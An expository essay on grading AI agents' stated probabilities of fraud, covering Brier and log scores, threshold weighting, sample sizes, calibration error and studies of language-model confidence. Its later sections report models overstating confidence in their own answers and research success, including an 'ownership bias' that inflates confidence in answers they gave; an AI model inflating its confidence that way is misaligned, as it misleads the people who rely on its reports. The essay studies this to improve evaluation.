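Agent A uses only the base rate and gives every file a 2% probability of wrongdoing. Agent B reads the same 1,000 files and flags 40 as suspicious. It gives each of those a 60% probability, and 12 turn out to involve wrongdoing. It gives each of the other 960 a 1% probability, and 8 of those involve wrongdoing.

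Agent B has a worse Brier score than Agent A, 0.0199 against 0.0196, even though B is more useful to an investigator. Files in B's suspicious group are guilty 30% of the time, 36 times as often as files in its other group. An investigator with time for 40 files would find 12 guilty ones with B's help. With A's help, she would have to choose at random and would find about one.

B's overconfidence about the 40 suspicious files cancels everything it gains by separating them from the rest. The true rate of wrongdoing in those files is 30%, so B's 60% is 30 points too high, while A's 2% is 28 points too low. The Brier score depends on the square of these errors, so B does slightly worse than A on these files. If B had written 30% and 0.83%, the actual rates in its two groups, it would have scored 0.0163.

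Human forecasters have made the same mistake. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts from his day and found that when the forecaster gave a probability of 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

A formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates what an agent knows from how badly it states it. Group the files by stated probability. In group k, let nₖ be the number of files, qₖ the stated probability and fₖ the share that is guilty, and let f be the base rate. Then

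$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(q_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{f(1-f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability, despite its name, is the penalty for poor calibration, so lower is better. Resolution, a form of discrimination, measures how far the guilty share in each group differs from the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so no agent can change it.

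| | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.0196 | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 |
| Agent B | 0.0199 | 0.0036 | 0.0033 | 0.0196 |
| Agent B, corrected | 0.0163 | 0 | 0.0033 | 0.0196 |

Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that each term is also a difference between two ordinary scores. Reliability is how much B's score would improve if its probabilities were corrected (0.0199 − 0.0163), and resolution is how much better the corrected B scores than an agent that always states the base rate (0.0196 − 0.0163). This version works for any scoring rule. A company that kept B's old records could replace B's 60% with 30% and have a useful agent, but no correction would help A.

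B's corrected score is slightly too good, because the corrections come from the same 1,000 outcomes used to grade them. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, this overestimates what recalibration can achieve. A fair test would apply the 30% and 0.83% to new files.

Because wrongdoing is rare, all of these scores look excellent on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. At a company where 40% of files involved wrongdoing, an agent that knew only this base rate and stated 40% for every file would score 0.24. A skill score removes this effect by assigning 0% to an agent that always states the base rate and 100% to a perfect one. On this scale B scores −1.7%, and the corrected B scores 16.7%.

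### The log score reverses the ranking

Under the log score, Agent A gets 0.098 and Agent B gets 0.078, so B now does clearly better. Correcting B's stated probabilities would improve its score to 0.071.

Most of the change comes from the 40 suspicious files. With a true rate of 30%, stating 2% instead adds 0.58 per file to the expected log score, while stating 60% adds only 0.18. The 60% is twice the true rate, and the 2% is a fifteenth of it. Because the two errors are similar in percentage points, the Brier score penalizes them about equally, but the log score penalizes the near-certain 2% about three times as much.

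Both rules are strictly proper, so neither gives an agent a reason to lie, but they disagree about which of two imperfect agents is better. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) says that such disagreements are not uncommon and that there is no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper rule over another. That is true in the abstract, but a 1989 theorem gives a company choosing between A and B a reason to prefer one of the rules.

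### A score as an average over thresholds

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, connected scoring rules to simple decisions between two actions, such as flagging a file or leaving it alone. Scale the costs of a false alarm and a miss to add up to 1, and the threshold for flagging is simply the cost of a false alarm, t, while a miss costs 1 − t. An agent that states q for a file with outcome y, and whose company flags whenever q is at least t, causes a loss of

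$$L_t(q,y)=\begin{cases}1-t & \text{if } y=1 \text{ and } q<t \quad\text{(a miss)}\\ t & \text{if } y=0 \text{ and } q\ge t \quad\text{(a false alarm)}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Schervish showed that, under some technical conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of these losses over all thresholds between 0 and 1, and the rules differ only in the weights.

The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2. For a guilty file, the agent misses at every threshold above q, and for an innocent file it raises a false alarm at every threshold up to q:

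$$\int_q^1 2(1-t)\,dt=(1-q)^2 \qquad\qquad \int_0^q 2t\,dt=q^2$$

These are exactly the squared errors. The log score gives threshold t a weight of 1/[t(1 − t)], which cancels one factor in each integral:

$$\int_q^1 \frac{1-t}{t(1-t)}\,dt=-\ln q \qquad\qquad \int_0^q \frac{t}{t(1-t)}\,dt=-\ln(1-q)$$

The log score's weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and 101 at 1%, and it grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0% or 100%.

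For the two agents, the total loss over the 1,000 files at various thresholds is as follows.

| Threshold | Loss with Agent A | Loss with Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 14.7 | 8.3 |
| 5% | 19 | 9 |
| 20% | 16 | 12 |
| 30% | 14 | 14 |
| 50% | 10 | 18 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 |

At a threshold of 5%, A flags nothing and misses all 20 guilty files, while B flags its 40 suspicious files and misses 8. At 50%, B still flags the 40 files, but 28 of them are innocent, and a false alarm counts as much as a miss. B leads to better decisions than A at every threshold between 1% and 30%, worse decisions at every threshold between 30% and 60%, and the same decisions at all other thresholds.

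The Brier score adds up these differences with equal weights. B gains 3.3 points over the lower range and loses 3.6 over the upper one, so A scores slightly better. With the log score's weights, B gains 27.2 points over the lower range and loses 7.4 over the upper one. Dividing each net total by 1,000 gives the gap between the agents' scores under that rule.

Scoring only flags is the extreme case, because it uses the loss at a single threshold. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) notes that this loss is itself a scoring rule of this family, with all its weight at one point. It is proper but not strictly proper, because any probability on the correct side of the threshold gets the same score. A test that announces a 90% threshold and counts flags has this defect. To be strictly proper, a rule must put some weight on every interval of thresholds.

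The same formula can also grade agents that will give only yes-or-no answers. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, draw a random threshold for each case and find out only whether the model's probability exceeds it. Twice the resulting loss is, on average, exactly the Brier score, so an evaluator can estimate the score without seeing a probability. However, the random thresholds add noise. By the paper's variance formula, they alone would give Agent A's score on the 1,000 files a standard error of 0.0026, nearly eight times the gap between A and B. The noise can be far greater for the log score, because it grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in its mistakes. An evaluator can avoid this noise by asking for the probability itself, if the agent is willing to state it.

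### Choosing a rule for rare wrongdoing

When wrongdoing is rare, most honest probabilities are small, and so are the thresholds for minor precautions such as asking for a delivery note. The Brier score gives only a tenth of its weight to thresholds below 10%. The log score gives slightly more weight to the range from 1% to 10% than to the whole range from 10% to 50%. The log score also gives heavy weight to thresholds above 90%, which matter when a company is deciding whether to accuse someone. Middling thresholds matter most when a false alarm and a miss are about equally bad, which is rare in fraud work, so the log score's emphasis on low and high thresholds is a good argument for using it.

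The argument against the log score is that it gives an infinite penalty when an agent states 0% for a file that turns out to involve wrongdoing, and good work on other files cannot offset it. The penalty has some justification, because a company that believed the 0% would refuse to check the file even if the check cost almost nothing. But language models write in round numbers, and an agent may write 0% when it means "very unlikely".

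Suppose Agent B rounds its 1% down to 0%. Its Brier score barely changes, from 0.0199 to 0.0200, but its log score goes from 0.078 to infinity because eight files in that group are guilty. Evaluators can avoid the infinite score by replacing 0% with a small number before scoring, but their choice of number can change which agent does better. B beats A's 0.098 if they use 0.1%, which gives B 0.088, but loses if they use 0.01%, which gives it 0.106. It is better to tell the agent in advance that the lowest permitted answer is, say, 0.1%, so that the agent rather than the evaluator decides what to write.

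A company that knows roughly which thresholds it will use can do better than either rule. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) derives versions of the Brier and log scores that average the losses only over a chosen range of thresholds. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 5% and 20%, the average loss over the 1,000 files is 17.5 with Agent A and 10.5 with Agent B. If they lie between 40% and 60%, it is 10 with A and 18 with B.

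Flores and colleagues show this effect in breast cancer data. Doctors often recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose risk exceeds a threshold, which ranges from 1.66% to 3% across guidelines. One of the four models they compared had the worst overall Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others) and the worst log score. Within the range of thresholds doctors use, however, it was the best by both measures. The researchers had tuned it for a threshold of 2%, and its large errors came at thresholds no doctor would use for this decision.

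The narrower the range, the less the score reveals about the agent's other beliefs. Flores and colleagues' restricted Brier score is proper but not strictly proper. For example, over a range of 5% to 20%, an agent that states 25% for a guilty file gets the same score as one that states 95%. The company therefore could not safely use those numbers for a later decision with a higher threshold, such as whether to call the police.

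Both costs and base rates can vary. *Weighted Brier Score* recommends giving more weight to the thresholds that matter in a given clinic, while *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) holds the cost ratio fixed and averages over different base rates. The second approach would suit a vendor whose agent reads files at many companies that are equally worried about false accusations but have different rates of fraud. In every case the evaluator needs the original probabilities. An organization that publishes them with the outcomes lets readers apply the weights that fit their own decisions.

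### How many resolved cases a low probability needs

A single outcome cannot show a stated probability to be wrong unless the probability was 0% or 100%. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench* that even an average log score combines the agent's own errors with the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect reader of the same evidence. On real files, nobody knows how much of the score comes from that remaining uncertainty.

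Many outcomes can show a probability to be wrong, but for small probabilities "many" is a large number. Suppose an agent writes 1% on n files and an auditor wants to know whether the true rate is 1% or 2%. If it is 1%, the number of guilty files will average 0.01n, with a standard deviation of about 0.0995√n. If it is 2%, the average is 0.02n and the standard deviation 0.14√n. For the auditor to have only a 5% chance of error either way, her cut-off must lie 1.645 standard deviations from both averages:

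$$0.01n+1.645\times0.0995\sqrt n \;=\; 0.02n-1.645\times0.14\sqrt n$$

The solution is √n ≈ 39.4, so she needs about 1,550 files. To distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%, she would need ten times as many. Distinguishing 30% from 60% takes only 27, so B's 40 suspicious files are enough to show that it is overconfident.

The difficulty is worse in practice, because someone has to establish the truth about all 1,550 files. The agent considers these files almost certainly innocent, so a company has the least reason to investigate them. The company could check a random sample instead, but it would still have to pay for hundreds of investigations that mostly find nothing.

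Ranking agents also requires many cases. In the example, A leads B on the Brier score by only 0.0003, about a tenth of the standard error of the difference. A single file could have reversed the order. If 13 of B's suspicious files had been guilty instead of 12, and 7 of the others instead of 8, B would have scored 0.0188 and beaten A. B leads on the log score by one and a half standard errors, which is stronger evidence but still not conclusive. An evaluator ranking two agents on rare wrongdoing should report the uncertainty of the difference and be slow to name a winner after 20 guilty files.

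### Expected calibration error

Many studies of language models report a different measure, the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort the cases into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin, they find the absolute gap between the average stated probability and the share of cases that turned out true. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Agent B's error is 0.04 × 0.30 + 0.96 × 0.0017, or about 0.014.

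Agent A's error is 0, because an agent that always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that this measure, unlike the Brier score, is not a proper scoring rule. An agent that knows something about particular files can get a worse result by using that knowledge imperfectly than by ignoring it.

The expected calibration error also depends on the bins. Suppose a third agent writes 1% on 500 files, of which 15 are guilty, and 3% on the other 500, of which 5 are guilty. It gives the lower probability to the group with more guilty files. But with ten equal bins, all 1,000 files fall into the bin from 0% to 10%, where the average stated probability and the guilty share are both 2%, so the error is 0. With bins two points wide, the two groups separate and the error is 0.02. When wrongdoing is rare, ten equal bins can put nearly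 every file into the first bin and hide most of what an evaluator would want to know.

Finer bins bring a different problem. Small bins contain few guilty files, so chance alone produces gaps. Because the measure ignores the sign of each gap, these chance errors add up instead of canceling. Even with a single bin, an agent that correctly states 2% for each of 1,000 files has an expected measured error of about 0.0035. Dai and colleagues tested a related but stricter measure that also checks calibration within subgroups, using simulated cases where they knew the true probabilities. Even the true probabilities had a positive measured error at every sample size they tried.

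Binning can also stop the three terms of Murphy's decomposition from adding up to the agent's Brier score. Siegert explains that this happens when the agent's probabilities vary within a bin, because the terms are calculated as if the agent had stated each bin's average. He avoids this by defining the terms as differences between scores.

### When two agents disagree about the same file

Agent A gives the 40 suspicious files a 2% probability of wrongdoing, and agent B gives them 60%. An employee named in one of those files could reasonably ask why the company should believe either number. Roth and colleagues' method for correcting such disagreements, Reconcile, relies on the Brier score.

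The procedure first collects the cases on which two models differ by more than some margin and splits them into two groups by which model gives the higher probability. For each model in each group, it calculates the gap between the average stated probability and the actual rate. It then finds the model and group with the largest error, defined as the group's share of all cases times the squared gap, and shifts that model's probabilities in that group toward the actual rate by the gap. Apart from rounding, each shift lowers the model's Brier score by the error. The procedure repeats these steps until the disagreements cover less than a chosen share of cases.

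With a margin of 5 points, A and B disagree only on the 40 suspicious files, where the true rate is 30%. B's 60% is 30 points too high and A's 2% is 28 points too low, so the procedure corrects B first, lowering its probability to 30%. The agents still disagree, so the procedure then raises A's probability to 30%. A, which could not tell any file from another before, now separates the suspicious files from the rest as B does, and B is no longer overconfident. After these two steps, the agents differ by no more than one point on any file, and both have a Brier score of about 0.016.

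The procedure always ends, because the Brier score cannot fall below 0 and each step lowers it by at least a fixed amount. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) tested it on five datasets, including COMPAS, which concerns criminal reoffending. They trained pairs of models that were about equally accurate but disagreed about individuals. The procedure converged quickly and left the models with almost identical predictions. They also found that when only one model is accurate about a minority group, the procedure preserves that model's advantage, whereas simple averaging can dilute it.

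The guarantee for new cases requires a lot of data. In Roth and colleagues' formula, the number of resolved cases needed grows as 1/(α³ε²), where ε is the margin and α is the share of cases on which disagreement may remain. For a margin of 5 percentage points and a share of 1%, that comes to 400 million, before constants and logarithmic terms. This is a worst-case figure, but a company with 1,000 files and 20 known frauds has so much less data that it should treat the reconciled 30% only as an estimate from 40 cases.

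Both sides must also accept the same record of outcomes, and they can agree and still be wrong. Two agents that overlook the same clue will agree from the start, so the procedure will change nothing.

Some disagreement can remain after the two corrections and still affect decisions. A now gives the other 960 files a probability of 2%, and B gives them 1%. If the company's threshold for a routine check is 1.5%, it would check all of those files using A's probabilities and none using B's. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) addresses cases where nearly equivalent models recommend different actions, and extends the procedure so that the models agree on the decision as well as the probability.

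Roth and colleagues also consider a person they call Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They admit they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. Because such people are few, they suggest, an organization can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favorable to the person. For an employee under suspicion, that would mean acting on the lower of the two probabilities until someone has examined the file.

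## How well language models state their confidence: ConfidenceBench and the studies before it

Nearly all the probabilities that researchers have collected from language models concern the models' own answers, which can be checked against a key. This work is usually summarized as showing that language models are overconfident, which was fair in 2023. By late 2026, it was true of some models on some tasks, while other results showed underconfidence.

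### The first studies, 2022 and 2023

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They first measured how often GPT-3 solved each type of problem, then trained it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, labeling each answer with the model's accuracy on that type. If GPT-3 got a type right 61% of the time, the label was 61%.

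The trained model was then tested on new kinds of problems. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen to fit the training problems. It was underconfident on these questions because they were easier for it than the training problems. On multiplication and division, its confidence scored no better than the constant.

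Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used token probabilities, which a model computes internally for each possible next word or piece of a word. On questions with lettered options, the probabilities that Anthropic's models gave the letters closely matched how often those letters were correct, especially in the largest model. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration, because the model chose that option too rarely.

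Those models had mostly learned only to predict text. Developers further train chat models to give answers people prefer, which can distort the token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, therefore asked chat models for verbalized confidence, a number written out in the answer. For comparison, they estimated the models' underlying probabilities by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. GPT-4's expected calibration error on trivia questions was 0.078 for the estimated probabilities and 0.024 for the written numbers. On questions about popular misconceptions, the written numbers were still better, but their error was 0.350. It fell to 0.198 when GPT-4 had to give four possible answers with a probability for each.

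Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, did the most to establish that models are overconfident. They tested five models on eight sets of questions. The models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and well above their accuracy. GPT-4 did best, but its average AUC was only 0.627, so its confidence was a weak guide to which of its answers were right.

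When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems in one test, it got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its expected calibration error was fairly low, at 0.064, but nobody could have used its stated confidence to find the wrong answers.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, published a test of 15 newer models in July 2026. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. There are 50 questions in each of four categories:

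- Spatial reasoning: for example, where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table.
- High-precision mathematics: calculations in several steps, where a single rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Word lookup: for example, the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter book.
- Unknowable questions: for example, the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026, which nobody can work out without having seen it.

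The researchers prompted each model for one of four letters and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that its answer was correct. The prompt defined 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Each model answered every question three times. The researchers scored a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would have favored models that refuse the hardest questions.

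A model that guesses at random and states its true 25% chance of being right has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875, which the researchers use as their baseline. Ten models beat it and five did worse: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The baseline is an odd standard for a model that knows most of the answers. It is fairer to compare the model with one that has the same accuracy but states that accuracy as its confidence on every question. The last two columns below show this comparison, with the result as a skill score.

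| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if confidence always equaled accuracy | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 28% |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −48% |

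Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score, but Gemini's score is partly due to answering more questions correctly, and Opus 4.6's stated confidence is more informative. Opus 4.1 falls short of the researchers' baseline even though its confidence is somewhat useful. Flash-Lite clearly fails. Its stated confidence is almost always near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it would have scored 0.25 by stating 50% on every question.

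The human tester was one volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so the tester's score of 0.105 does not measure how well people in general do. It is also too close to the two best models' score of 0.103 to rank the tester against them, because those models' scores varied by more than 0.002 from run to run.

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting and about 0.12 at the standard and high settings. Newer models were not always better, since Flash-Lite was among Google's most recent models.

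On the unknowable questions, the best models tended to state 25% confidence but were right considerably more often. Perhaps some options were more plausible than others, although the human tester got only 28% of these questions right. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider underconfidence preferable to overconfidence for most uses, which is reasonable for exam questions but may not be for suspicions of fraud.

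### Why the error changes direction

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. Nearly all of them were underconfident on easy science trivia and SAT reading questions.

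Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder or easier, which leaves the model overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty without changing the subject. Given a person's sex and minimum age, the model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability. For the one-year range, models stated 34.2% on average when the true chance was 9.6%.

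Across all the ranges, the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, stated 53.5% on average against a true 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models stated 66.5% against 52.8%. Even the best possible guesses would have been right only 56.8% of the time, so most of the uncertainty lay in the world rather than in the models' knowledge. This is often true of suspected fraud too, but a model may have learned death rates from published statistics, whereas nobody publishes how often suppliers without delivery notes are fraudulent.

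An audit of product recommendations, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026), shows the same change of direction more starkly. Ravikumar gave four models from different companies a user's 30 most recent choices and asked for ten recommendations, along with a confidence from 0 to 100. Depending on the model, 97.3% to 99.4% of the recommended films existed in the catalog, but only 39.0% to 50.7% of the recommended Amazon toys did.

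The models' average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 throughout. All four were therefore underconfident about films and overconfident about toys. On a third catalog, of local businesses, three were underconfident and one was overconfident. Whether a study finds these models underconfident or overconfident can therefore depend on which catalog it uses.

The confidences also barely helped to filter out bad recommendations. When Ravikumar discarded the least confident ones at several cut-offs, the share of nonexistent items never fell by more than 1.65 percentage points. Ravikumar argues that the models were probably rating how good a recommendation was, not how likely the item was to exist. An agent asked how confident it is about a supplier could similarly rate how thorough its own review was. Asking for the probability of a precisely defined wrong should make this less likely.

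### Newer models and faulty answer keys

Developers rarely publish calibration results for their new models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed reports and model cards from nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the evidence on recent models comes from small outside studies.

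One fairly encouraging study is *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* by Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), which tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions in September. The confidence that the models wrote with their answers had an AUC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, with expected calibration errors of 0.029 and 0.048. These figures are rough because DeepSeek gave only nine wrong answers and Sonnet eight. When asked in a separate request to assess its finished answer, DeepSeek was clearly underconfident, stating 77.6% on average when it was right 90.9% of the time.

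Meyer and colleagues also measured confidence by asking the question three more times and counting how often the model repeated its answer. This worked much worse, with AUCs of 0.765 and 0.790. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Someone who asks one agent about a supplier four times should not treat the replies as independent opinions.

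Their study also shows that a faulty answer key can make a model look overconfident, for example when the model is 99% sure of a correct answer that the key marks wrong. The two models scored 86% and 88% before the researchers checked the errors by hand, and 90.9% and 91.9% after the check, which also removed one disputed question.

Ravikumar's audit had a larger problem of this kind. A common title-matching method counted 93.8% of a sample of recommended toys as present in the catalog, while a human annotator found that 48.9% were. That method would have made the models seem underconfident about toys as well. Undetected frauds could similarly distort a test of an agent's suspicions.

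*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) is the closest of these studies to an auditor's work. Agents built on leading models from six companies searched a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. The folder held only the documents containing the evidence in one version of the test, and many irrelevant documents as well in the other.

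With the small folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in every answer and averaged 98.5%, but was right 82.9% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 92% and was right 89% of the time. The full folder made the search harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence hardly changed, at 98%, although its accuracy fell to 79%. Fable 5 lowered its average confidence to 88%, but not by enough to match its accuracy, which fell to 81%.

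These figures depend on an automatic grader that Sánchez later found unreliable. Under the original grading, the six models stated at least 80% confidence for 72% of their wrong answers in the full folder. A provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%. Confident errors were common under both gradings, but the exact size of the gaps is unreliable.

A model was by far the most overconfident when it predicted its own success at research. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. They removed unsuitable problems. For the 87 that remained, the model's probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

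The model produced an impressive nine new theorems and counterexamples, but its probabilities were very poor forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.351. They were still useful for ranking the problems, since the model solved three of the eight it had rated at 80% to 89% and only two of the 42 it had rated at 50% to 59%. Asking for 100 problems may have inflated the probabilities, because a model that found only 20 promising ones would have had to overstate its chances on the rest.

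### From exam questions to suspected fraud

Language models are still overconfident on hard tasks, such as long document searches and research problems, and some models state near-certainty on almost any task. On many easy tasks, models are now underconfident, and Opus 4.6 was underconfident overall on a mixed test. Anyone who says that language models are overconfident should name the model and the task, and give the accuracy as well as the confidence.

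A multiple-choice test is a poor guide to how an agent will judge fraud, partly because it seldom calls for low probabilities. The best of four options has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a model should rarely state less. Most honestly stated probabilities of fraud should be far lower. A model could therefore do very well on ConfidenceBench and still be unable to distinguish a 1% suspicion from a 5% one. Kadavath and colleagues covered low probabilities by asking models whether proposed answers were true or false. Their largest model was well calibrated over most of the range but overconfident near both ends, so answers it rated as almost certainly wrong were right more often than its probabilities implied.

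The four options also give a model a default of 25% when it knows nothing, and the ConfidenceBench prompt even includes that number. An agent reading a folder of invoices has no such default. If it cannot tell whether a supplier is honest, it should state the base rate of fraud, which it usually doesn't know. It may write 50% because that sounds neutral, but if only 2% of suppliers are fraudulent, 50% is a serious accusation. Kadavath and colleagues saw something similar when they asked models, without giving any examples, whether their own answers were true. The probabilities were typically close to 50%.

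Exam questions nearly always include the right answer among the options, but when an auditor asks which of eleven payments is fraudulent, the right answer is often "none". Models in 2022 chose "none of the above" too rarely, and newer ones may or may not do the same. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models' confidences in four mutually exclusive options added up to well over 100%. An agent that separately assesses fraud, clerical error and an honest explanation could likewise overstate the probability of all three.

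The hard-easy effect suggests that an agent checking mostly honest files might be too suspicious. If 2% of files involve wrongdoing, an agent that always answers "no wrongdoing" is right 98% of the time. Measured by accuracy, this is an easy test, and models tend to be underconfident on easy tests. If the agent states 90% confidence in each "no", it gives every file a 10% probability of wrongdoing, which is five times the true rate. A company that investigates files above a 5% threshold would then investigate them all.

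## How the way of asking changes the stated number

An agent that has just accused a supplier of fraud may state a higher probability of fraud than one that has read the same invoices but made no accusation. The relevant experiments used exam questions and coding tasks, not accusations. They show that a model's stated confidence depends on who seems to have given the answer, when the model is asked for its confidence, and what scale the prompt specifies.

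### Confidence in an answer that looks like one's own

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* separates instruction tuning from the chat format, two features of every chatbot. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The chat format is the set of markers that distinguish the user's text from the model's. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects to six open-weight models (models anyone can download) from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned one.

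When confidence was read from token probabilities, the base models had an average expected calibration error of 0.062. Instruction tuning raised it to 0.193, and adding the chat format raised it to 0.220. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with instruction tuning and by another 1.1 with the chat format. Instruction tuning therefore accounted for most of the increase in calibration error.

The main experiment varied who seemed to have given the answer. A tuned model saw a question with one answer, either as its own earlier reply or inside the user's message. The researchers then measured the model's confidence in the answer in one of three ways. They computed the probability of the word "true" when the model judged the answer, asked it for a percentage, or asked it to choose one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1.

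| Way of asking | Average rise in confidence when the answer looked like the model's own | Calibration error, model's own answer | Calibration error, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Phrases | 26.8 points | 0.501 | 0.240 |

The errors are large partly because the models had to rate all four options of every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. Many of the answers that the researchers attributed to the models were therefore ones the models would never have chosen, but the models' confidence still rose.

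The size of the effect varied widely. For percentages, the rise was 1.5 points in the larger Llama model and 35.4 in the larger Qwen model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the rises were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points for the three ways of asking. On school mathematics, popular misconceptions and questions without listed options, the average rises for the six open models ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points.

The researchers call this "ownership bias" and suggest that a model rates an answer as more likely to be correct because it gave that answer. A tendency to agree with users would have produced the opposite result. Their remedy, which requires no retraining, is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is. For phrases, this brought the average error below that of the base models. The two prompts differed in wording ("your answer" and "the answer"), so the experiment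 can't show how much of the effect came from the position in the chat, though a company that adopts the remedy would change both the wording and the position.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found a similar effect without asking for a number. They had Google's Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice from a supposed second model and let it choose again. In some runs Gemma could see its first answer, and in others "xx" replaced it. Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its mind 13.1% of the time when it could see the answer and 32.5% when it could not. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence, measured from token probabilities, by about 21 points, although the answer told it nothing new about the city. The bias vanished when the researchers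 told Gemma the answer came from another model.

### Asking before the flag, after it, or somewhere else

After an agent flags a supplier, its own accusation may inflate the probability of fraud it states, though this is an inference from these results and not a finding. Suppose the agent would have put the probability at 35% if it had accused nobody. A rise of 18 points would take it to 53%, past a threshold of 50%. If 35% was the correct probability given the evidence, the inflation would add 0.18², or 0.032, to the agent's expected Brier score. An agent that has cleared a supplier might instead state a probability that is too low.

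To test fairly whether a model states a different probability when it raised the flag itself, researchers could show it the same records and the same flag twice, once as its own message and once as a colleague's. Comparing the probabilities for flagged and unflagged suppliers would not reveal this effect, because an agent flags the suppliers it finds most suspicious.

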